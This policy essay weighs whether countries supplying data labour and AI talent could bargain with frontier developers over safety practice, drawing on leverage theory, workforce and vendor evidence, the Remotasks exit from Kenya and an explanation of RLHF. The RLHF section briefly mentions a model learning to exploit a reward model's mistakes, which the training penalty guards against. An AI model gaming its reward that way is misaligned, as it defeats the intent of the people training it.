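# Talent and data-labour supply as leverage over frontier AI developers

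## What would it take for a country to bargain with its workforce?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nearly all have their headquarters in the United States or China. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, counted 164 frontier models released in 2025, including 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones.

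These companies largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They set their own risk thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards, delay a release or stop. A company with high thresholds can release models sooner and benefits most from doing so, but people in every country the models reach share the risk. Their governments have few legal means to object. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

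Some of these governments do, however, oversee a supply of labour that developers buy. India, Kenya and the Philippines are supplying countries, meaning that their nationals or residents provide research, engineering or data work to foreign developers. Data work is paid human work that produces, labels, rates or checks the data on which developers train and test AI models. It includes rating answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers usually buy data work from a vendor, a company that hires or contracts the workers and sells their output.

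A supplying country might be able to attach safety conditions to its talent or data labour, meaning demands about a developer's safety practice, such as outside testing, incident reporting or a lower risk threshold. For instance, its government might bar vendors on its territory from doing data work for developers that refuse outside testing. A developer would then have to let the testers in or buy its ratings elsewhere. Such a demand has the advantage that outsiders can check compliance, since the testers either get access or do not. If the demand were only that a company "be safer", the two sides would be left arguing over whether it had complied.

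Whether the announcement changes anything depends on leverage, the ability to change another party's conduct by credibly threatening to withhold something it needs.

### Three kinds of supply

Discussions of "talent" tend to run together people whose home governments have very different powers over them.

Researchers who have emigrated are subject to the law of their new country, so their home government cannot order them to stop working at a laboratory in San Francisco. It can try to bring them back, or it can try to stop others from leaving by imposing exit controls, which require people to get state permission before they travel or work abroad.

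Engineers who stay at home and work for foreign firms remain under their government's authority, unlike those who emigrate. The firms' local offices need permits, pay taxes and must obey labour law. But the firms can often give the same work to a team in another country, where that government has no authority.

Data workers also live in their home countries, but many never deal with the developer. They have a short contract with a vendor or an account on an online platform, and may not know whose model they are rating. A government that wanted to cut off a particular developer would first need to learn which vendors serve it.

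Threats also differ in scale and timing. A halt to data work could hurt a developer within weeks if it had no other source, whereas a halt to emigration reduces the number of newcomers but leaves existing staff in place. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 percent after 2017, with an 80 percent drop in 2025 alone, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on AI export controls that lists the loss of talent as an American vulnerability. In 2025 American organisations still released the 68 frontier models in Akimitsu's count. This suggests that a developer can keep going for some time with the staff it already has, though one year is too short to show that the loss did no harm.

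### Four tests for leverage

A supplying country has leverage only if its supply matters to the developer and is hard to replace. Its government must also be able to withhold that supply and withstand the consequences. If a country fails to meet even one of these conditions, its threat is weak, however well it meets the others.

The concern with what each side would lose goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined, among other cases, Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of central and southeastern Europe. Both partners gain from trade, but if a break would hurt one far more than the other, the less dependent partner can use the prospect of a break to get its way. Hirschman thought this power could arise from ordinary commerce between big and small or rich and poor countries, without any deliberate policy.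 Data work for foreign developers may provide a large part of the income of the towns where the workers live, yet be a small part of a developer's spending. In that case the supplying country depends more on the trade than the developer does, and the developer has the leverage.

A buyer that can easily switch to other sellers depends little on any one supplier, even a large one. Economists call this substitutability: how cheaply and quickly a buyer can replace one source of supply with another. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) builds it into a modern version of Hirschman's measure. The measure starts with how much more one country depends on imports from another than the reverse, then gives less weight to sectors with a high trade elasticity, where buyers switch readily when prices change. A country could therefore have a large share of the world's data work and still score low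 if buyers can easily switch to other suppliers.

Leverage also depends on how long buyers would take to replace a supplier. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists what gives a supplier power over a bottleneck besides market share: switching costs, the time it takes to approve a new source, buyers' stocks and the time it takes to build new capacity. Using a strong position also weakens it. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers, as Siyi Liu recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), an essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge. New chemical plants take years to build. Replacing raters doesn't require a new plant, though how long it takes to train new ones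 is an empirical question.

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) is the standard reference on the government's power to withhold. They argue that newcomers to an economic network tend to connect where others already have, so a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can then watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call the second power the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service through which banks send payment instructions. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank shut out of it had no comparable service to join. The United States and its European allies could shut banks out as long as they agreed.

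In this account, a state needs both authority over a hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. The United States had jurisdiction over much of the internet's core and could gather information there, but Farrell and Newman found that it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut out of the network. A labour ministry with no register of vendors, and no law under which it could tell one to drop a client, would have the same problem at a more basic level.

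Labour probably does not fit Farrell and Newman's theory. They say in a footnote that markets with many suppliers and no need for network infrastructure are unlikely to behave as the theory describes, and data work looks more like such a market than like SWIFT. If data work has hubs, they are the large vendors and platforms, but the state with authority over a vendor may not be the state where its workers live. The workers are also spread across countries, vendors and contracts, which makes joint action hard. In advanced chip-making equipment, by contrast, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print leading-edge chips, so a customer it turns away has no other seller.

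### The bargain in plain algebra

A simple model shows how the tests fit together. Suppose that a country supplies *v* hours of work at a price of *p* an hour, and that the developer's next source charges *q*. If the country withdraws, the developer pays *v*(*q* − *p*) more for the same hours. It also loses time while it finds, trains and checks new people. Call the cost of that delay *d*. The country's workers, meanwhile, give up *p* and earn *r* in whatever other work they can find, so the country loses *v*(*p* − *r*). If the safety condition would cost the developer *s*, the developer concedes only when

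*v*(*q* − *p*) + *d* > *s*.

Suppose the country supplies 10 million hours of work at $5 an hour, the next source charges $7, and the workers' alternative pays $2. Withdrawing the work would then cost the developer $20 million plus the delay, and cost the country $30 million. On wages alone, the country loses more. This happens whenever the workers' hourly pay would fall by more than the developer's hourly cost would rise, which is likely where the work is well paid by local standards and other poor countries also offer it.

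Now suppose the condition is a round of outside testing that delays a release by four weeks, and each week of delay costs the developer $50 million. The condition then costs $200 million. The extra wages offset $20 million of that, so the developer gives way only if losing the workers would delay the release by more than 3.6 weeks. This threshold depends little on the cost of a week's delay. At $500 million a week, it would be 3.96 weeks. For any condition whose main burden is delay, the developer's choice depends mainly on whether losing the workers would delay the release longer than the condition would.

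The model leaves out several things, and most of them favour the developer. The developer would suffer the delay once, while the condition would apply to every later release. It keeps the ratings it has already bought, and if it expects the threat, it can sign up a second vendor or collect more ratings in advance. It may also doubt that the government will follow through, and if it puts the chance at one in four, the sum on the left falls to a quarter of its value. The effect of scale is harder to judge. A country that supplied a very large number of hours would raise *q*, because rivals could not take on so much work at once, but it would also lower *r*, because its own workers would all be looking for other jobs in the same month.

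The low pay of data workers is, by itself, little evidence of whether a country that supplies them has leverage over AI developers. It does limit what the country can achieve by raising prices. By Akimitsu's formula, if an input takes a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. If one country's data work made up 1 percent of a model's cost, doubling its price would add about 1 percent to the total. This is a problem for proposals that work through price, such as the suggestion in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) that supplying countries raise pay for data labelling or taxes on it. Refusing to supply an input that makes up a small share of cost can still give a country strong leverage if no one else can supply it, but gives almost none if many can. Gallium is a negligible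 part of a chip's cost, but China produces about 99 percent of it, so when the Chinese government banned exports to the United States in 2024, it had leverage over buyers who could not make the chips without it.

A further objection is that a country gives up money when it asks for safety instead. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) uses bargaining theory to argue that unequal economic dependence does not by itself give the less dependent party political influence. When two parties bargain over money alone, the price they settle on already reflects who needs the other more. To get a political concession as well, the stronger party must give back some of its economic gain, and the exchange happens only if it leaves both sides better off than the bargain over money did. So a government strong enough to insist on outside testing could instead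 have raised wages to $6. It would have to prefer the testing and explain that preference to the workers.

Wagner's argument also implies that a deal is most plausible when the condition is easy for the developer to accept and valuable to the government, which makes incident reporting a better candidate than a much lower risk threshold. Wagner also assumes that the parties have already bargained hard over price. Data workers who accept a vendor's rate one by one probably have not, so some of their combined bargaining power may still be unused. This favours the supplying countries, but only if somebody can organise the workers to bargain together. Wagner's analysis covers two parties, and he expected unequal dependence to matter even less with more than two, because the weaker side could look for other partners.

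### Where others look for influence

A growing literature covers how "middle powers", roughly the states that matter in AI without building frontier models, can influence the two that do. Several contributors count people among these states' assets. Siyi Liu includes talent in the AI supply chain, along with energy, raw materials, chips and data, and says countries at different points in the chain have different bargaining levers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists talent among the resources that Europe, Japan and South Korea have enough of if they pool them. *Sovereign by necessity* goes further and treats human expertise as a key capability that states control to differing degrees.

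When the same writers discuss bargaining strength, they mostly cite inputs other than labour. Siyi Liu's examples are ASML's machines, purified silicon, chip-design software and American legal reach over data on foreign servers. Brookings points to lithography, high-bandwidth memory and industrial data, and to public procurement, on which EU authorities spend about 2 trillion euros a year. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests that energy may give these countries their highest potential leverage.

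They usually pass over people because people leave or their work moves elsewhere. Chatham House treats talent as a retention problem. Its example is DeepMind, which grew out of British research. Google bought the company in 2014 for around $500 million, and a steady stream of AI specialists then moved to the United States. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, lists talent among the inputs on which the United States and China already outmatch everyone else. In a separate essay, Leicht advises governments to look for bottlenecks in lithography, specialised data, robotics and industrial production, and warns them against relying on knowledge services that the great powers could replace or move at low cost. That warning seems to cover both remote engineering and data work.

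These judgements carry some weight, but they mainly concern how a country can secure access to AI and a share of the gains, and only secondarily, if at all, how it could change a developer's safety practice. The writers also have richer countries in mind. Leicht defines the group as most advanced economies outside the United States and China. His list includes India, but his definition would exclude Kenya. For this reason, Schwab and colleagues do not require a country to be economically advanced, noting that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations in their sample. Such countries have no lithography industry to bargain with, so the comparison with ASML is irrelevant to them, and their workforce may be the best leverage they have, even if it is weak.

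Some analysts agree that a country should not try this alone. Siyi Liu favours small coalitions of states with complementary strengths, and Leicht recommends joint negotiation. Brookings also recommends a coalition, but argues that its members should not use their supplies as leverage, because doing so would invite a confrontation with Washington. This concern has a recent basis in a June 2026 American export-control directive, which required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. If a supplying country's banks and hospitals relied on such models, it would need to consider the possible loss of access in addition to the *v*(*p* − *r*) it already stood to lose in wages.

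## Who does the data work, and can a developer move it to another country?

A government that wanted to withhold data work would need to know how many of its people do it. Published estimates of the global workforce range from 400,000 to 435 million people, mostly because they count different things.

The largest estimates come from the World Bank's *Working without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023), which tries to count everyone who finds paid work through an online platform, whatever the work. Datta and Chen used platforms' websites and web traffic to estimate that there are 154 million registered workers, which they think may be too low. A web survey in 17 countries gave an estimate of 132.5 million people whose main job is online gig work, or 435 million including people who do it on the side. These totals include workers such as freelancers who handle marketing for small firms, and neither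 method separates out people who label data. Even so, Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* gives the same range as a count of "data laborers".

The smallest estimate comes from Alok Aggarwal, who runs the start-up ScryAI. In ETtech's *Indian gig workers toil at frontlines of AI revolution* (2024), he put the number of annotators worldwide at more than 400,000. He expected it to double every three years and reach almost 6 million by 2040, but at that rate 400,000 people in 2024 would become about 16 million.

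Vendors publish figures too, but they count sign-ups. TELUS Digital's *Why data neutrality is more critical than ever* advertises a community of over 1 million members. AIMultiple, which compares vendors, lists 4.5 million workers for LXT, the parent company of the platform Clickworker. Some of these accounts are probably idle, and one person can hold several. AFP (2025) interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms. Full-time jobs are much rarer than accounts. The National's *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) cites an Oxford Economics study, funded by the American vendor Scale AI, that credited the industry with earning opportunities for nearly 200,000 people and another 9,000 full-time jobs.

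The national figures are no more reliable. A report on data annotation by NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association, estimated that 70,000 people in India did the work full-time or part-time around 2020, with about 60 percent of revenue coming from the United States. ETtech's figures for 2024, from the recruitment company TeamLease, are 20,000 full-time annotators and 50,000 contractors on international platforms. The total is again 70,000, although the industry was supposedly growing fast over those four years, so at least one of the two totals is probably wrong or out of date. Just Tech's *AI Labor in Asia* refers to "millions" in India and the Philippines, but bases this on the whole outsourcing industry.

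More than 2 million Filipinos do "crowdwork", according to informal government estimates cited in The Washington Post's *Scale AI's Remotasks workers in the Philippines cry foul over low pay* (2023). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Scale AI creating race to the bottom* reports that the Post's investigation found at least 10,000 people in the country on Remotasks, Scale AI's platform for data workers. Philippine officials regarded annotation as part of the "informal sector" and did not know what the workers earned, according to *Today's WorldView* (2023). Kenya seems to have no national count. AFP mentions an association with 800 members, but that figure is only a minimum.

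A labour minister could not work out from these figures what share of the world's data work the country does, or even *v*, the number of hours it could withhold, but could be fairly sure that many other countries do the same work. Datta and Chen found online gig workers and their clients in 186 countries. According to a 2021 International Labour Organization study cited in Manila Bulletin's *Digital sweatshops*, almost half of online freelance work was in India and the Philippines. But in Datta and Chen's data, all low- and middle-income countries account for only 40 percent of traffic to gig platforms. The two measures differ because traffic includes clients as well as workers, and neither is specific to data work.

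Rich countries have data workers too. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) cites 2018 research which found that three quarters of the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an early marketplace for small online tasks, lived in the United States. A survey of 160 American data workers, conducted with help from the American communications union CWA, found poor conditions much like those in poorer countries. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton, about to start a doctorate in literature, who answered an online advertisement for training language models. These workers put a rough ceiling on *q*, the price of a developer's next-best source, because if every poor country withdrew at once, a developer could still hire at home for English-language work, at American wages.

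### From the developer to the worker

Tubaro and colleagues traced the supply chain behind one task, in which a worker in France checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users' requests. The client, an American technology company, had gone to a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website and used a Spanish subcontractor to recruit. A contractor in Italy managed the work from day to day. Few chains are that long, but most have the same basic parts.

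The developer defines the task and often supplies the software. An employee of Sama, an American outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi, said that she did all her work for Meta on Meta's own tools and that Sama added only time tracking (Arends 2026, *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*). A developer that supplies its own tools doesn't have to rebuild its systems when it changes vendors. Its only contract is with the vendor, whose name it usually doesn't disclose.

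Because of this secrecy, the best list of vendors comes from outsiders using public sources. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies, used the business database Crunchbase to find almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI (*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, 2026). It then looked for the suppliers of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and found at least 30 between them, including 18 for Amazon and 15 each for Google and Microsoft. The true numbers are probably higher, since the list cannot include contracts that nobody has disclosed. The search did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, so how many vendors those two use is still unknown.

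SOMO's main conclusion is that vendors depend on the technology companies that hire them. Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that a single technology company accounted for 48 percent of one vendor's profits. The technology companies keep contracts with several vendors at once so that none can lock them in. Hirschman's argument about unequal trade fits this relationship well. The weaker party here is the vendor, which is one step closer to the developer than any worker or labour ministry.

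A developer can drop a data vendor within two months. On 21 January 2024, Google told the Australian vendor Appen that all their contracts would end on 19 March, according to the Alphabet Workers Union (2024). Appen told the stock exchange that it had no prior warning. It lost work worth $82.8 million a year, about 30 percent of its $273 million revenue, according to AIwire (2024). Google said it was streamlining its use of vendors. Dias notes that American data workers had demanded $14 an hour instead of $10 before Google ended the contract, though the order of events doesn't prove that one caused the other. The union counted at least 2,000 affected workers, all in the United States and Canada, so living in Google's home country did not protect the American workers.

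The vendor knows the client, holds the contracts with both the client and the workers, and decides where the work goes. Remotasks' *Community Guidelines* list geographic location among the criteria for assigning tasks, along with hardware and whether a worker has completed sign-up. A platform like this can drop a country by changing who is eligible, while an outsourcing firm with its own offices first has to deal with leases and staff contracts.

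A vendor may recruit workers through a local subsidiary or subcontractor. Scale AI's Philippine entity, SEPI, recruited freelancers in Cagayan de Oro, Mindanao, to work in at least seven places, including a five-storey building where some 900 people worked in shifts. Scale AI would not give *Today's WorldView* details of SEPI's operations. Arends reports that in other supply chains, contracts pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens.

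Workers usually know the least about which companies are behind their work. Dias found projects with nicknames such as "Spoofy Doo" in place of a client's name, and workers often have to sign a secrecy agreement before they start. Brookings reports that many Kenyans on Remotasks did not know it belonged to Scale AI. Five African content moderators had to request their personal data from their employers to find out more about the companies behind their work, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive*. In the same account, the sociologist Antonio Casilli says that firms sometimes don't know how many workers they have.

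A supplying country can enforce its law against the worker and perhaps the local subsidiary, but they are the least likely to know who the client is. The government could require every vendor to disclose its clients. Large firms with local offices would probably comply, but a foreign platform without one could ignore the rule or leave.

### Which work a buyer can move easily

The study by Tubaro and colleagues is the most useful evidence on why some data work goes to anonymous freelancers and some to stable firms. It draws on questionnaires, interviews and visits in three main settings. It distinguishes three uses of data work: preparation, in which people produce or label training data; verification, in which they check the output of a system already in use; and impersonation, in which they secretly do what customers believe the software is doing.

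| | France | Madagascar | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 2018–19: 908 questionnaires, 92 interviews | 2020–22: 294 questionnaires, 215 interviews, observation at four firms | 2020–22: part of a survey of Spain and Latin America with 2,428 questionnaires and 58 interviews |
| Usual arrangement | Individuals at home, on a French platform | Employees of small local firms with mainly French clients | Individuals at home, on international marketplaces |
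| Typical tasks | Recording speech, tagging images | Data entry, map updates, checking live camera images | Solving captchas, taking selfies, liking and reviewing posts |
| Workers' position | Over two thirds have another job | Employment contracts, often short | Heavy dependence on the platforms for hard currency |

Buyers mostly purchased preparation at arm's length, taking whoever was available at the going price and owing them nothing afterwards. They cared more about volume and variety than about who did the work. When workers had to see confidential material or understand the client's technology, buyers were more likely to use what the researchers call embedded arrangements, with a firm they knew and trusted. Some of these projects lasted several years. In one, workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo watched camera feeds from French shops for thieves, while the shops believed they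 had bought an automatic system. A client hiding this from its customers has good reason to stay with a discreet supplier.

In the arm's-length part of the market, one platform limited Venezuelans to 10 percent of the tasks in its international projects, partly to get a more varied group of workers and partly because it considered their work poor. Tubaro and colleagues blame the quality problems on power cuts, slow internet and old computers. The quota was temporary, and some Venezuelans got round it by writing scripts or disguising their location. But while it lasted, the platform was turning away most of the labour Venezuelans offered, so it would have had little reason to worry if their government had threatened to withhold that labour.

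Dias found a project, open in six countries at once, that asked for photographs and videos of identity documents. It paid Americans $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7. When a buyer already has workers in six countries, losing access to one country leaves a gap only if the buyer needs that country's documents.

This evidence is a limited guide to frontier models because the researchers finished their fieldwork in 2022, before RLHF became a large business. They also say that their samples are too different for strict comparison. Rating an unreleased model's answers involves the client's secrets, so by the researchers' reasoning this work should tend to go to embedded firms. But the nicknamed projects suggest that a developer can hide its name and send each rater only a few answers at a time, and then the work can stay at arm's length.

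### Remotasks leaves Kenya

Remotasks' departure from Kenya in March 2024 is the clearest case of a platform abandoning a country that supplied its workers. Scale AI had launched the platform in 2017 to build a global pool of cheap labour, according to reporting for the Pulitzer Center, and counted OpenAI among its customers. In *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), the company wrote that employees and contractors around the world supported its RLHF work.

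Remotasks had support in the Kenyan government. On 16 January 2024, President William Ruto opened a digital hub at a college in Nandi County, according to Mwanaspoti's *Online gig site Remotasks exits Kenya*, and he was photographed there with a Remotasks user. Less than two months later, Pulse's *Remote jobs firm that Ruto praised has abruptly ended operations in Kenya* reported the company's exit.

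In December 2023, before the president's visit, AirTM, the service through which many workers received their pay, told them it was investigating money from Remotasks, and they found they could not withdraw it. AirTM later froze accounts, saying people had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. This account comes from *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024). Okinyi is a former Remotasks worker and union organiser who collected testimony from others, so his interviews describe individual cases and don't show how common they were.

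Remotasks then emailed its Kenyan users to say that it was ending operations in their location "effective March 8, 2024", had removed them from their projects and would pay them for completed work. It gave no specific reason, according to Wanga's *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (2024). Accounts differ on when the email arrived. Some users said they had received it the week before the site became inaccessible on Tuesday 12 March, according to Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (2024). Others shared it only that Tuesday evening, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Remotasks Website Suddenly Goes Offline Sparking Fears Among Kenyans* (2024). Okinyi says the accounts closed on 9 March. At best the workers had a few days' notice, and many discovered the closure when they tried to log in.

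A spokesperson later told the news site Rest of World that the company had acted for "enhanced security protocols" and blamed the lack of notice on an administrative error, according to Jon Gold in *Computerworld*. Workers in Nigeria and Pakistan lost access in the same month, and Remotasks stopped taking new workers in Thailand, India, Poland and Vietnam, among other countries. CBS News observed that the Kenyan shutdown came as workers there were starting to complain in public. Those complaints may have influenced the decision, but they would not explain why the company also cut off workers in Pakistan.

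Kenyans.co.ke reported that thousands of workers relied on the site. Okinyi interviewed one man who could not pay his rent and moved in with a friend, and another who had no money for his sick child's medical bills. The company told CBS News that it had paid for all work that met its guidelines, which the workers dispute. Wanga reports that users asked the president to get Kenya back on the platform's list. The government might have set terms for the company, but workers were asking it to bring the company back.

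Evidence that the closures hurt Scale AI or its customers is much harder to find. None of the reports mentions a late project or a dissatisfied client. Gold notes that Scale AI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $13 billion, an increase of 80 percent, when news of the closures broke. Investors apparently did not see the closures in three countries as a serious threat to the business. But Scale AI was a private company with secret contracts, so a project that ran two weeks late in the spring of 2024 would probably never have become public.

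It is also uncertain whether the Kenyans' tasks went to another country. A month before the exit, Scale AI's *Working Location Policy* (2024) restricted generative AI projects to listed countries, which could vary by project, and allowed for identity checks. Scale AI may have moved the tasks to workers elsewhere, or it may equally have had less use for the kind of labelling that Kenyans did. If it had less use for that labelling, there was little to replace, and the exit is not evidence of what replacing it would cost.

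Some of the work probably stayed in Kenya. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a trade in European and American accounts, run partly from Kenyan telephone numbers, in which the account's owner and the person doing the tasks split the pay. One WhatsApp group for this trade was called "Remotask Accounts", though nothing indicates that the company was involved. If Kenyans kept working under borrowed names, some of Scale AI's replacement workers were people it had just turned away. Some workers would get around a government embargo in the same way, because people who have lost their income have a strong reason to rent a foreign account. The platform would then record their work as coming from Germany or the United States.

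### Recruitment through messaging groups

Unlike Remotasks, some Chinese AI companies recruit workers in Kenya without using a name or a website, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, which summarises another investigation by Rest of World. Middlemen find students and recent graduates through WhatsApp groups, sign them up on Google Forms and pay them through M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-money service. The workers have no written contract and often do not know which company they work for.

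The workers label video for shifts of up to 12 hours, for as little as 700 shillings (about $5.42). During a trial period, applicants must classify up to 20,000 clips a day with 90 percent accuracy, and if they miss the target, the whole team can lose the work. After the trial, the load rises to 26,000 clips a day, which leaves less than two seconds per clip even in a 12-hour shift. The middlemen post performance rankings in the groups every day.

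These arrangements are a serious gap in any plan to bargain with developers, since nearly half of the frontier models in Akimitsu's count are Chinese. The report doesn't link the video labelling to a particular frontier model. But if a Chinese developer did rely on such workers, the Kenyan government would have no vendor to regulate or contract to inspect. It could look at M-Pesa payments, although a transfer from a middleman to a student looks much like any other transfer between two people. A rule that applied only to registered firms would therefore affect American developers, who generally use established vendors such as Sama or CloudFactory, but not their Chinese competitors. It would also give the American companies' vendors a reason to copy the Chinese method.

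### What slows a move, and what it costs

Training new workers delays a move to another country. SEPI ran a "boot camp" for new Remotasks workers in Cagayan de Oro, and the firms in Madagascar trained and supervised their staff to meet each client's standards. A firm that loses access to workers in one country has to repeat this process with new people. The delay is shorter for simpler tasks, since solving captchas takes no course, whereas learning to judge a long answer against detailed guidelines might take weeks.

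Secure premises also take time to set up. Confidential work may need an office with controlled entry, like the Sama building in Nairobi where employees checked in by fingerprint or another biometric. But vendors mostly rent their offices, and almost nothing about these sites is hard to reproduce. SEPI paid more than $2 million in rent in the Philippines in 2021, a small sum for a company of Scale AI's size. Its offices included a room above a computer shop.

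Language limits the choice of country more than buildings do. French companies went to Madagascar partly because about a quarter of its people speak French. A client that needed French speakers could not have moved the work to Venezuela, but it could have moved it to another French-speaking country, or to France at a higher price. Developers have the widest choice for work in English, and India, Kenya and the Philippines all have many English speakers. These countries would have the most leverage over work in their own languages, which a developer could move to fewer places, though some speakers live abroad and a developer might decide to do without the data.

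Quality control is probably the most underestimated cost of moving data work. A new team may charge the same hourly rate but make more mistakes, and the developer may not notice until it has trained a model on the data. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions, argues that without binding rules the market for data work favours speed, scale and low cost. If so, buyers may be moving work to get a lower price and accepting a loss of quality that the contract doesn't show.

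Developers have also changed vendors for reasons unrelated to wages. When Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, Google planned to leave, because vendors often see a client's private data and unreleased products, and OpenAI soon wound down its work as well. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* cites the vendor Handshake's description of data labelling as a commodity with low switching costs. Handshake was competing for Scale's departing customers, so it had an interest in making the switch sound easy. Still, Google and OpenAI did switch, and several rivals picked up the work.

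That episode shows developers moving between vendors, not between countries. Scale AI's rivals could have hired the same people in the same towns. A national embargo would apply to every vendor in the country, so a developer could not escape it by signing with another local firm. The Remotasks closures are therefore more relevant to a government than the Scale AI departures or Google's break with Appen, but they are also the case where there is the least information about what happened to the work.

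Google, OpenAI and Remotasks each chose to leave, so these examples probably understate the disruption an embargo would cause. A company that leaves by choice can finish its current projects and arrange a replacement before giving notice. Under an embargo, the government would choose the date, which could fall in the middle of a training run. In the earlier example, the developer gave way only if losing the workers delayed it by more than about 3.6 weeks. A delay that long is hard to imagine for tasks already open in six countries. It is possible for a trained team in a secure office, working on a confidential model in a language with few other suppliers, but only if the developer has no second team doing the same work elsewhere. SOMO's finding that large buyers keep several contracts running suggests that they usually have one.

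## Can a developer train frontier models without low-paid data work?

*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome* argues that the influence of supplying countries depends on RLHF remaining crucial to training and on those countries remaining attractive places to do it. Since the paper was written in 2023, developers have found ways to train models with much less rating by hand, but they spend more than ever on human data. They are also buying a different kind of data, much of it from lawyers, doctors and programmers in rich countries.

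### RLHF, step by step

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, is a well-documented early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it. The company started with GPT-3, a base model that had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. A base model has learned a great deal, but it may continue a question instead of answering it.

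Contractors' work began at the next stage. They wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties.

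OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, which *RENEW* (2026) sets out in full, turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

*P*(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

The probability that a person chooses A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A scores one point more, and 88 percent if A scores two points more. The developer fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

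The last stage, reinforcement learning, needed no raters. The model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point, so that it would not learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work through Upwork, a freelance site, and Scale AI. If each ranking took half an hour, the 33,000 rankings would have needed about 16,600 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for 40 people. The earlier example of a country withdrawing its labour assumed 10 million hours. Nineteen of the contractors answered a demographic survey, and 22 percent of them were Filipino (about four people), 22 percent Bangladeshi, 17 percent American and 5 percent Indian. If the Philippines had banned this work, OpenAI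 would have lost a handful of raters.

Their work still greatly improved the product. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The numbers grew quickly after that. ChatGPT's fluency depended on thousands of people at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the people who train AI. The demand also recurs, because a developer can repeat the comparisons on each new model's answers. Ratings from two years ago mostly concern mistakes that newer models no longer make, so stockpiled ratings probably lose value over time.

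### Ratings by models

In AI feedback, a model, rather than a person, compares the answers, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using one principle at a time, and trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then used similar principles to choose the better of two answers, and its choices replaced human rankings of harmlessness in training the reward model. In this first version, people still rated how helpful the answers were.

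People also had to write the principles and check that the model applied them sensibly. But a small team at headquarters can do that work, and it replaces tens of thousands of judgements by contractors.

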